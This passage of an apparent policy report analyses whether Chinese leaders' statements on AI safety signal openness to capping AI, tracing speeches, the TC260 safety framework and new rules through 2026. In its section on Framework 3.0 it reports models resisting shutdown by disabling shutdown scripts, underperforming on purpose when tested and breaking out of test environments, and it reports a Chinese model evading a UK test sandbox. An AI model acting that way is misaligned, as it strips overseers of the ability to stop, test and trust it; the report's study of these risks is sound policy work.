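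The largest inference drawn from the statements is that leaders who worry about AI also favor restraint. MIRI goes furthest, describing China as consistently willing since at least 2017 to engage on global AI governance. Its memo lists Xi and Ding alongside scientists such as Yi Zeng, who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Zeng clearly wants restraint, but he doesn't speak for the Politburo, and the officials on the list mostly ask for discussion and shared rules. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, makes the smaller and safer claim that China has repeatedly shown itself open to international dialogue on AI safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, one of the Chinese experts whose views Concordia AI collected in May 2026, wants cooperation to be reciprocal, with each side sharing incident reports and model-testing methods.

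Reciprocity matters because a worried government could sensibly refuse to stop alone. Suppose Chinese leaders count the harm from a one-year halt as 1 unit and the harm from an AI catastrophe as 200. They think a year of unrestrained work carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, with Chinese laboratories contributing 0.4 percentage points and American ones the rest. Halting alone would reduce the expected harm from catastrophe by 0.4% of 200, or 0.8 units, which is less than the harm from the halt, even before they count the ground lost to the Americans. A joint halt would reduce it by 4 units, so they would accept a joint halt but refuse to halt alone. Until someone offered them a joint halt they could verify, they would behave much like leaders who had no interest in stopping.

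Xi has endorsed one joint limit on AI. In November 2024, he and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI. Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser, so he has some stake in the statement being seen as important. The statement supports the idea that Xi will accept a rule that binds both sides, but it restricts a use of AI that neither side is known to want.

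### Safety in the service of growth

Most contributors to the DigiChina forum put more weight on economics. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China believed it could win its competition with the United States by adopting AI widely, without racing to AGI. She linked this to a principle Xi introduced in 2020, that economic transformation should guide priorities in science and technology. It would explain why, after ChatGPT appeared, the government worked on market reform and wider access to computing power and data instead of putting its main resources into a few chosen AGI companies.

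If the gains from AI come from factories, hospitals and offices, leaders have a practical reason to care about safety. A hospital won't buy a diagnostic system that invents results, and a single bad accident could put off other buyers for years. Rules would then naturally cover particular uses, since those are what customers buy and where accidents happen. A commentary in China Daily similarly describes governance as "an enabling framework rather than a restrictive regime". It also distinguishes the Global AI Governance Initiative and the later Action Plan, which address the world, from the "AI+" campaign, the core policy at home.

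Fear of falling behind strengthens the case. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in the forum that Xi called for domestic chips and software in direct response to what the leadership probably saw as an "existential threat from falling behind". Triolo meant losing to the United States, whereas AI safety researchers use "existential" for human extinction. The Economist found that most of China's security officials considered falling behind America the bigger risk. It quoted Zhu Songchun, a Party adviser who runs a state-backed AGI programme, comparing AI's importance to that of the Mao-era project to build long-range nuclear weapons.

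Concordia's own staff provided some support for the growth reading. Wagner and Zhou concluded that Xi's speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's account of the March 2025 legislative session, the premier's annual work report added references to large models and robots but did not address AI safety. The state planners' report did promise to integrate safety and ethics into AI research and applications, which is a small gain for safety, but its wording treats safety as part of development.

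An expert draft of a national AI law supports the same reading. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published its third version in March 2025. According to Concordia AI, it keeps a licensing system for high-risk applications, which ties licences to what a system is for, and Article 24 would have the government review its regulations and change or abolish any that hinder innovation or compromise safety. The draft isn't official, but the scholars who wrote it are influential.

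The balance between the two aims also shifts over time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Chinese AI policy had moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leaders saw China's technological and economic position. If this is right, a weaker economy or a rival's lead could lead officials to loosen a rule even if their view of the danger had not changed. A promise of stricter supervision made when the leaders felt confident might therefore not last.

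The difficulty with Loke's argument is that it could also support a cap. If China expects to win by adoption, a cap set well above what its factories need would barely constrain it and would hold back the Americans, who care more about the frontier. The way Chinese developers define AGI probably resolves this difficulty. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that Chinese laboratories define it as AI "smart enough to do human work". By that definition, a more capable model can do more jobs, so a cap on ability would eventually limit adoption too.

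A more serious problem is that rules on uses don't fit general-purpose models well. The same model can write advertisements, control machinery or help somebody break into a computer network, and once its developer has published the weights, no regulator can be sure what people will do with it. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's 2026 forum on Xi's Shanghai speech, expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Such tests would measure what a model can do, so rules in China may already be moving beyond uses, though the tests would still be conditions for release. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group said that China still imposed only modest requirements on foundation models, the large models on which companies build applications.

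A preference for growth isn't enough to support the claim that China would *never* cap AI, since a catastrophe would be terrible for growth. In the earlier example, leaders who put the total chance of catastrophe at 0.2% instead of 2% would gain only 0.4 units from a joint halt and lose 1, so they would turn it down. They could value growth and human life exactly as the worried leaders do and disagree only about how likely a disaster is.

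Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, summarising an article in The New York Times, describes China as generally viewing AI as a manageable technology whose benefits outweigh its risks. Concordia AI reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could bring a loss of control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Neither source shows what Xi thinks. But the think tank's reason would weaken as AI became more capable. The growth reading may therefore describe China's policy accurately for some years and then stop doing so after a frightening accident.

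### Words for foreign audiences

The diplomacy reading rests largely on China's earlier record. In 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration that called for an end to mass surveillance. Huang, in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, points out that this pledge would have banned China's own practices. If Beijing could sign that declaration without changing what it did, its signature under a sentence about human control is weak evidence that it will act on it.

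Huang also traces how complaints about American policy entered China's language on AI ethics. A position paper that the Foreign Ministry submitted in Geneva in November 2022 discussed human rights and algorithmic fairness in terms an American organisation might have used, but it also denounced the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development. In the July 2023 Security Council speech in which he asked for a stop button, Zhang Jun, the ambassador to the UN, also accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony through exclusive clubs. MIRI's memo leaves out this accusation. In Huang's view, Beijing used the Initiative that followed to court developing countries with a promise of equal access and to fight controls that hurt China most at the frontier, where it was behind.

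Other analysts describe the commercial side. *Behind China’s Plans to Build AI for the World* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts Western governments' efforts to write the rules of the road with a China that is "building the road itself". A later article in War on the Rocks credits Beijing with gaining influence in developing countries through "lofty rhetoric" about development and inclusiveness. It expects the spread of Chinese standards to help Chinese companies sell their models abroad and to raise costs for American ones. Schaefer thinks popular open-source models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026), in Australia's The Strategist, remarks drily that Xi "said all the right words" in Shanghai.

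Some of these writers also see a political aim. A May 2026 essay from the Carnegie Endowment argues that China wants global rules on AI to mirror the Party's authoritarian norms at home. China Media Project thinks the Party's language of shared destiny reinforces a doctrine of non-interference and puts the state before individual freedoms. On this view, Beijing sincerely wants these rules, but they have little to do with preventing an AI catastrophe.

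Sheehan gave a simpler motive for one of China's most cited gestures, signing the Bletchley Declaration. Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would exclude China from AI governance. Signing kept China in the discussions and created no new requirements, so it had reason to sign whether or not its leaders shared the fears in the text.

American officials have mostly based their arguments on the race with China. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance described AI as an "arms race" with China and said that if the United States paused for safety, it might find itself "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", as reported in The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*. His argument assumes that China would keep developing AI if America paused, whatever its leaders had said about brakes. Stokes (2026), an analyst at CNAS, leaves the question open. He favours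 talks on military AI partly because they would put pressure on Beijing. If China "withdraws or grandstands", he writes, Washington will look like the responsible party.

China's leaders also talked about AI safety at home, which the diplomacy reading does not easily explain. They did not need to put AI into a national emergency plan to impress African or Asian governments, and the plenum's clause is an instruction to Chinese officials. A sceptic can reply that "safety" means something else at home. Graylin and colleagues heard from contacts close to the regulators that in practice it meant security and control of information. They concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support in Beijing, and that joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse had better prospects.

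China Media Project found a similar contrast in Chinese companies. Zhipu, a developer of large models, regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety. When asked about exchange programmes involving the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in western China, its model gave a stock statement about the government's efforts to preserve ethnic cultures. But a company that censors its chatbot can still fear losing control of a more powerful one.

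The audience's priorities are another problem for the sceptics. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity-building. If Beijing only wanted to please the governments of developing countries, it could have talked about training and computing power and left out the warnings.

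Lu suggests that the leaders' audience may also include people worried about AI. In 2025, more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a call for red lines on AI development. Lu argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, the leaders gain more from showing that they share such people's concerns, because this makes China more credible as a world leader in AI. She leaves open whether the change in tone is "strategic or opportunistic".

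Talk of safety can also serve as an argument against chip controls. Several Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that laboratories short of computing power were more likely to cut corners on testing, so if the United States cared about safety, it would let them have more. They may be right about the testing. But the argument supports looser chip controls, which Beijing wanted anyway, and a laboratory that got the extra chips could use them to train a stronger model.

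Cooperation could be useful even if China's motives were insincere. Graylin and colleagues accept that each of China's offers requires little sacrifice, but consider the sceptics "right about motive but wrong about consequence". They would judge an agreement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side a new way to check on the other. Their precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain enemies. Their test is sensible for deciding whether to negotiate, but it doesn't settle whether Beijing would keep a promise that came to hurt its interests.

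### Where the readings part

Each reading fits a different text best, depending on the text's audience. The plenum's clause, which is addressed to officials, is the best evidence that the leaders are worried. The April 2025 speech is mostly about chips and applications, so it fits the growth reading, and the Initiative fits the diplomacy reading. The leaders may also disagree with one another. The Economist described a split elite in 2024, and a text that several camps have to approve can easily contain all three motives.

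More quotations from the same speeches are unlikely to show which reading is right. But the readings lead to different expectations on three questions, and later evidence can test those expectations.

| Question | If the leaders are worried | If they want safety for growth | If the words are diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangers do they mean? | Loss of control and mass-casualty misuse, as well as everyday harms | Harms that put off users or cause unrest, such as accidents, fraud and lost jobs | Abroad, whatever the audience fears; at home, mainly political content |
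| Did the words become binding rules? | Yes, including duties on developers of frontier AI | Yes, on uses and releases, with looser rules when growth is weak | Few beyond control of content |
| How does Beijing respond when others propose restraint? | It accepts limits that bind both sides and that it can verify | It welcomes talks and standards but refuses a cap | It praises cooperation, asks for access to chips and avoids commitments |

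The question about dangers is the easiest to study, because officials and standards bodies have published long lists of them, but also the easiest to get wrong, because a committee can list loss of control even if no one above it cares about that risk. Binding rules are better evidence because companies have to spend money to comply with them. But a government could require developers to test models before release either because it is worried about AI or because it wants growth. Only a power to stop training would clearly suggest worry.

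Beijing's response to a fair proposal for restraint should be the best evidence for telling the readings apart. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) expects each country to make its most important decisions about AI at home, by a "cold calculus" of its own interests. If so, a Chinese refusal to stop alone, or to accept a limit that locked in an American lead, would reveal very little about what the leaders fear. Refusing an equal limit that both sides could check would be strong evidence against the worry reading. If Beijing accepted a limit that held back China's best laboratories, that would be hard to explain as growth policy or diplomacy.

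## Which dangers the leaders have in mind

China's top leaders and their officials have named at least eight dangers from AI. Whether their warnings suggest support for limits depends on which dangers the leaders have in mind. A leader who fears that people could lose control of AI might accept a cap on its capability, or at least a duty to stop when a test goes badly. Fear of job losses or foreign dominance gives a leader no reason for such a cap, and may lead them to want more capable AI.

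| Danger | Where it appears | Limit it would call for |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation and disorder | The Initiative; Chen Yixin, September 2026 | Use limit; release condition on a model's output |
| Terrorism, crime and hacking | The Initiative; Chen | Use limit; release condition; perhaps a conditional halt if a model gave anyone dangerous skills |
| AI in war | The Initiative; Chen | Use limit if rivals agree to one; otherwise none |
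| Dependence on foreign technology | Xi, April 2025 and January 2026; Chen | None; calls for more capability |
| Unequal access | The Initiative; Li Qiang, July 2025; Xi, July 2026 | None; calls for sharing |
| Damage to cultural diversity | Xi, July 2026 | Use limit, or rules on training data |
| Lost jobs | The Party's study guide, 2024 | Use limit, such as rules on layoffs |
| Loss of control | Xi, July 2026 | Conditional halt; possibly a capability ceiling |

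Most of these dangers are not reasons to put a ceiling on AI capability. Small, cheap models can already write convincing rumours in bulk, so a ban on training stronger ones would do little against disinformation. Filtering what chatbots produce and punishing people who misuse them would do more, and China does both. The case is less clear for jobs, because a stronger model can replace more workers. But a government worried about unemployment can restrict layoffs or pay for retraining without giving up the extra output that stronger models bring. Xi did not mention jobs in his Shanghai speech.

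Dependence on foreign technology and unequal access are reasons to build and spread more AI. In January 2026, Xi told the Politburo to take "extraordinary measures" against the foreign chokepoints that hold back China's future industries, the Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline (2026) reported. Li Qiang's first suggestion at the 2025 Shanghai conference was to make AI accessible to everyone, according to Geopolitechs. A year later Xi warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI", for which the obvious remedy is to share models more freely.

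### Control by whom

"Human control" could mean that operators control their own systems, that the state controls the AI on its territory, or that humanity stays in charge of machines. If a fraudster runs a model that does everything he asks, he has full control of it but the state has none. If a model keeps running after its engineers try to shut it down, nobody controls it, which is what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control. Filing rules and content filters may help against the fraudster, but they do nothing about a model that its engineers can't shut down.

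The leaders' words support more than one of these meanings. The Initiative made human control a duty of R&D entities, which suggests control by operators. In Shanghai, Xi wanted to secure human control mainly through laws and warning systems, which are mostly the work of governments. But in the Chinese text of the speech (Xi, 2026), he said 人类控制之下, literally "under the control of humankind", and he used the same noun when he asked how humankind should get along with machines that think. He was contrasting people with machines rather than officials with companies. He most likely meant that humanity should stay in charge and that governments should ensure this.

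Foreign specialists are more cautious. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, warned that the meaning of "control" varies widely in Chinese AI policy. She also cited an essay that the Party's main theoretical journal published the day before Xi spoke. The essay seemed to widen the meaning of human control to include preserving people's judgment and power. By that standard, a judge who signs whatever a program recommends has lost control even if the program works perfectly. The remedy would be a use limit, in this case a rule that a person must make the decision.

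### Loss of control in Xi's own words

At a Politburo study session on 30 January 2026, Xi asked officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, such as loss of control (失控) over technology, ethical failures and the abuse of data. The session was about future industries, including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and AI-powered robots, so he was not speaking about AI in particular.

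The public did not learn of this wording for four months. In the official readout, which the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) carried at the time, Xi asked officials only to guard against "related risks". The reference to loss of control came out on 31 May, when the Party journal Qiushi released the text of his speech, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). Editors may have added the phrase before printing. But if Xi said it in January, the readout left it out, and other readouts may have similar omissions. The absence of loss of control from the April 2025 readout is therefore weak evidence that Xi wasn't thinking about it.

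Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 reached the public unfiltered. He spoke live on television, as ul Khaliq reported, and Xinhua released the full text. Near the start, he listed four questions that he said humanity has to answer. The official English version of the first is "How to get along with thinking machines?" The Chinese is closer to "When machines begin to think, how is humankind to get along with them?" The others were how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the divide keeps widening.

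Xi came nearest to treating AI as more than a tool with his question about thinking machines, but he didn't answer it. When he turned to risk, he said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary published two days later, made the question sound even more ordinary. It began with machines that "think for themselves", then listed biased algorithms, information cocoons (feeds that show people only what they already like) and the abuse of data. It mentioned preventing AI from getting out of control and harming human welfare, but didn't explain how that might happen. It also stressed that making AI trustworthy did not mean putting shackles on its development.

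In the speech, Xi also asked countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), a phrase that has attracted attention abroad. Arcesati thought the distinction might show concern about flaws in the design of models, which would be inherent in the technology and not a result of how people use it. That is possible, but Xinhua's writers gave ethics, data security and regulatory systems as examples of these risks, which doesn't suggest that they were thinking of models with aims of their own.

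The strongest passage comes at the end, and its Chinese wording is stronger than the official English translation. In the translation, Xi says that with AI "advancing at a staggering speed", people must constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control. In Chinese, he says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve those measures. This comes close to admitting that the danger grows with the technology. But Xi wanted the safeguards to keep up with AI and did not suggest slowing AI down until they do. In the same sentence, he asked for precision in how far regulation goes, which warns officials against regulating too much as well as too little.

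Xi's language about danger grew stronger. He spoke of "potential risks" in 2018 and of unprecedented ones in April 2025, but he did not name loss of control in either readout. Risk also appeared earlier, moving from the fifth of six paragraphs in the 2025 readout to the second of four points in Shanghai. Xiaomeng Lu wrote in the DigiChina forum that leaders used to leave safety until the end or mention it briefly alongside other topics. She added that Xi had also given AI safety more attention at a national science conference a few days earlier.

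Xi's remedies had barely changed since April 2025. In Shanghai, he devoted more than a quarter of his paragraph on risk to a complaint about countries that overstretch the idea of national security, which is how Beijing describes American chip controls. Xinhua's short English summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), kept this complaint and the phrase about human control but left out loss of control. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), a December theory article in the Party's own newspaper, the People's Daily, later quoted Xi's call for risk awareness and described security and controllability as an important precondition for AI's "high-quality development".

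In Shanghai and in the four main texts of 2023–2025, no leader described how AI might escape human direction, for example by deceiving its developers, copying itself or resisting shutdown. No leader spoke there of AI that surpasses people, either. Xi did neither in his 2024 letter to Andrew Yao. The Politburo did mention general AI in April 2023, but as something for officials to promote. Arcesati seems right to conclude that it isn't clear that China's leaders worry about AI's alignment with human intentions in the way AI safety researchers do.

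### The State Security minister's six risks

Two months after the Shanghai speech, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a much more detailed account of AI's dangers. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) reported that it appeared on 13 September 2026 in China Cyberspace, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, under the title 全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展 ("Build a strong security barrier around AI and promote its sound and orderly development").

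Chen began by summarising Xi's views. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he described security as a "baseline requirement" and, in the same paragraph, asked for a "systemic leap" in China's AI capabilities. He then set out six risks, which the finance portal JRJ (2026) reprinted in Chinese:

- Political security: hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and stir up conflict.
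- Hacking: AI finds and exploits flaws in software much faster, which endangers China's critical infrastructure. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- Spying and leaks: foreign agencies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign AI products.
- Monopoly: countries that lead in AI use export controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back.
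- Social governance: opaque algorithms and tampered data may amplify bias, responsibility for automated decisions is hard to assign, and the law lags behind.
- War: whoever has the better algorithms for seeing, judging and striking will hold the initiative on the battlefield.

Five of the six headings involve a human opponent, and none is about an AI system acting on its own. The closest is automated decisions, but Chen's concern was who is to blame for them. He did describe people losing control of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. His example was "Lobster", an open-source tool that became popular in China in the first half of 2026, and the danger was that someone could remotely take over its permissions on a user's device.

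Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concluded that Chen saw the risks mainly as matters of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, went further in comments to The New York Times, which World Journal's *中國國安部長警告* (2026) relayed. He thought Beijing treats AI safety as a contest rather than a shared human task and would not give up data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement.

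That is a fair reading of Chen's article, but extending it to the whole leadership is risky. Chen runs an intelligence service, whose job is to look for enemies, and he ranks well below Xi. He may have left loss of control off his list because other ministries handle it. Bloomberg also noted that he did not mention the calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. The Foreign Ministry answered one of those calls the next day by complaining of "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). But Anthropic's chief executive published his appeal only a day before Chen's article came out, so Chen had almost certainly finished writing by then.

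Of Chen's six risks, hacking gives the best reason to limit capability, because stronger models are better at it. A minister alarmed by Mythos could reasonably want an agreement that nobody would train such models without strict safeguards. He would have much less reason to restrict only Chinese laboratories, since the models he named are American and China would need strong models to find and repair flaws before others exploited them.

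Chen's proposals follow the second line of thought. He asked for more research on chips and basic software and, Lianhe Zaobao reported, for faster construction of data and computing infrastructure. To control risks, he wanted stronger security reviews, an AI supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, and regular safety guidance for companies and government departments. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he also wanted faster progress on laws covering the research and development of AI as well as its use. Such laws could cover the training of a model, which rules on uses and releases do not. In the accounts of his article, though, Chen does not specify what the laws should forbid.

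Xi raised human control again at the White House on 24 September 2026, where he put AI first among the subjects for the two countries to discuss. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that both countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control". Taken literally, this means more than control over each AI system, and could include control over the pace of development. But this is the English version of a short speech at a welcoming ceremony, and he did not explain the phrase.

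The newspaper also reported, citing an unnamed US official, that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. This evidence is second-hand. The official may have had good intelligence, but the newspaper did not explain how the official knew, or whether it was leaders, scientists or the public who were worried. The account fits the change in Xi's language since January, but the published speeches are better evidence of that change.

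## What became of the promised supervision system

In the two years after the Central Committee called for an AI safety supervision system, Chinese officials and experts wrote a great deal about the dangers of AI but turned little of it into binding rules. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was still asking for an AI supervision platform.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks and suggests remedies, is the most detailed official account of the dangers. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published a new version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration.

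### Three versions of a voluntary framework

TC260 released version 1.0 of the Framework on 9 September 2024, seven weeks after the Party published the plenum's decision. China Media Project treated it as a first look at the promised system. The timing fits, but according to the introduction to the English text, SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. Version 2.0 had the same purpose, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Framework therefore officially implements a diplomatic text rather than the plenum's order to officials, which may be one reason why it only advises.

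In version 1.0, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that would "independently acquire external resources, reproduce itself, generate self-awareness, and seek external power", and compete with humans for control. This warning came last in a long list that included leaked state secrets, discrimination and foreign attempts to block China's supply chain. China Media Project described the document as a roadmap, "or even a wishlist", rather than binding law.

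Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. etnet's *【ＡＩ】《人工智能安全治理框架》2.0版發布* (2025) reported that China's internet emergency response centre had led the drafting, and that the result was again a technical document. It added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The drafters also sharpened the warning, saying that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). They also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance, in a commentary on the regulator's website quoted by China Daily.

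*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. It treats version 2.0 as a statement of what China's technical experts and policy advisers think, which seems right. TC260 described AI seizing control 16 months before Xi is first known to have mentioned loss of control over technology, so the leaders probably got their language on this subject from their advisers.

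By version 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, influence was clearly running the other way too. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says it seeks answers to the four questions Xi had asked in Shanghai two months earlier. It also describes as present some dangers that version 1.0 had placed in the future. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour cites industry reports of models that refused to stop when told to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so they could continue a task. Other models performed badly on purpose once they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The framework concludes that such behaviour raises new problems for people's ability to control and interrupt AI. Its preface adds that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and asks whether its speed and direction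 will exceed what people can foresee and control.

This is much closer to what AI safety researchers fear than anything Xi has said in public, but the remedies are mild. Under the principle on loss of control, everyone should now "promote" the building of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. Xi had asked the Politburo for the same things 17 months earlier, and the word "promote" suggests that officials had not finished building them. On catastrophic risks, TC260 wants people to "actively study" common guidelines. It also calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority".

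The list of risks is broad enough to support any reading of the leaders' motives. Its "inherent" safety risks include both a model resisting shutdown and a foreign government using export controls to cut off China's chips. The South Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (OhmyNews, 2026) describes the clause on export controls as the most notable in the document.

The grading of risks, which has five levels according to OhmyNews, is the nearest thing to a danger threshold. TC260 wants the grade to depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. A hospital tool with ten million patients might therefore rank above a far more capable model that only a hundred researchers use. Including intelligence could lead to rules based on capability, but the document is voluntary, so a grade can't oblige a laboratory to stop anything.

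Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called the Framework a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against, although it isn't compulsory. Companies need the Cyberspace Administration's cooperation to launch a chatbot, so they have good reason to follow advice it has approved. The Framework is also useful abroad. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson cited version 3.0 the day after its release, when reporters asked about American researchers' warnings, Rediff reported.

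Turning the principle into a rule would require a definition of loss of control, which Chinese experts had not settled. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguished a system's failure to work as people intend from people's loss of the ability to operate and manage it. A chatbot that ignores instructions fits the first description even if any engineer could switch it off. Regulators who used that meaning would constantly be halting ordinary faulty products.

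Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, admitted in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Another official described a plan for companies to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results and regulators to carry out spot checks. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, so a regulator might learn about a dangerous training run only if the company reported it.

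### The emergency plan and the missing institute

The revised national emergency plan of February 2025 has more authority than the Framework. The Central Committee and the State Council issued it jointly, so ministries and local governments have to follow it. But it only lists AI safety among the risks to monitor. This gives officials a reason to collect reports on AI accidents, but the plan doesn't require developers to report them or set a level of danger at which anyone must act. It could help officials carry out a halt that some other rule had authorised.

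The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared at the Paris summit the same month, has no regulatory powers. According to Concordia AI, Lu Chuanying, a scholar at Tongji University, suggested that month that China set up a body to coordinate safety work among government, industry and researchers, possibly modeled on the US AI Safety Institute.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected the new world AI organisation to replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The organisation now exists, but it has no evident role in testing models. One of the more worrying findings about a Chinese model came from abroad. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security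 Institute.

### Laws and five-year plans

In October 2025, the Party's Central Committee addressed AI again in its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), adopted at its fourth plenum. The committee asked for stronger AI governance through better laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, the same four things Xi had listed in April. It also included AI among the emerging fields in which China should build up its national security capacity. But it gave more space to using AI across the economy and wanted China to "seize the commanding heights" of industrial applications. The recommendations direct ministries and local governments, and set no limits on what companies may build.

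On 28 October 2025, five days after that plenum ended, the legislature's standing committee amended the Cybersecurity Law to cover AI for the first time. The changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, and to building up training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The commitment on safety supervision is close to the July 2024 plenum's wording, so part of the promise now has a basis in law.

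However, the article places this legal duty on the state, so no company can break it, and it sets no test or penalty. An official could cite it to justify either inspecting a laboratory or building a data centre for one.

A general AI law could supply what Article 20 lacks, but officials were still studying one. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. The unofficial expert draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences includes a provision that would protect employees who report serious dangers or falsified safety assessments, and punish companies that retaliate against them. This would help a regulator learn about problems in laboratories it can't observe directly. Concordia AI considers the timing of any law uncertain.

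### AI agents and the first compulsory standard

Officials have moved fastest on AI agents. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the state economic planners and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on them. The agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk and asked developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. They also said users should keep the final say over what an agent decides on its own.

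Press reports describe these as requirements, but Mondaq's legal commentary *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理* classifies the guidelines as a policy document. A company that ignored them would probably face pressure from regulators before a fine. The rule about the final say limits how agents are used. The request for a means of blocking an agent comes closer to a conditional halt than anything else in official texts from these years, but it covers agents already in use and would not stop a developer from training a stronger one.

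Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reported that China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the first of its kind in the world. This could be a firmer step, since most Chinese technical standards are only recommended. Standards marked GB are compulsory, those marked GB/T are recommended, and those marked GB/Z, including an existing one on identifying agents, are just guidance.

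Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, said on 1 September 2026 that frontier models breaking out of test environments and attacking real systems called for particular vigilance. The drafters could respond by requiring developers to test for such behaviour before release. Release would then depend on a model's capabilities, whereas China's existing filing rules for public chatbots mostly cover the content they produce.

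| Step | Date | Legal force | Who must obey | Limit it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Advice | No one | None that binds |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | None | No one | None |
| National emergency plan | February 2025 | Order to officials | Ministries and local governments | None; could help carry out a halt |
| AI Plus plan | August 2025 | Order to officials | Ministries and local governments | None; promotes adoption |
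| Framework 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Advice | No one | None that binds |
| Fourth Plenum recommendations | October 2025 | Party decision | Party and state bodies | None |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force 1 January 2026 | Statute | The state | None |
| Guidelines on AI agents | 8 May 2026 | Policy document | Officials directly; developers through later rules | Use limit; asks for a way to block a running agent |
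| Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Advice | No one | None that binds |
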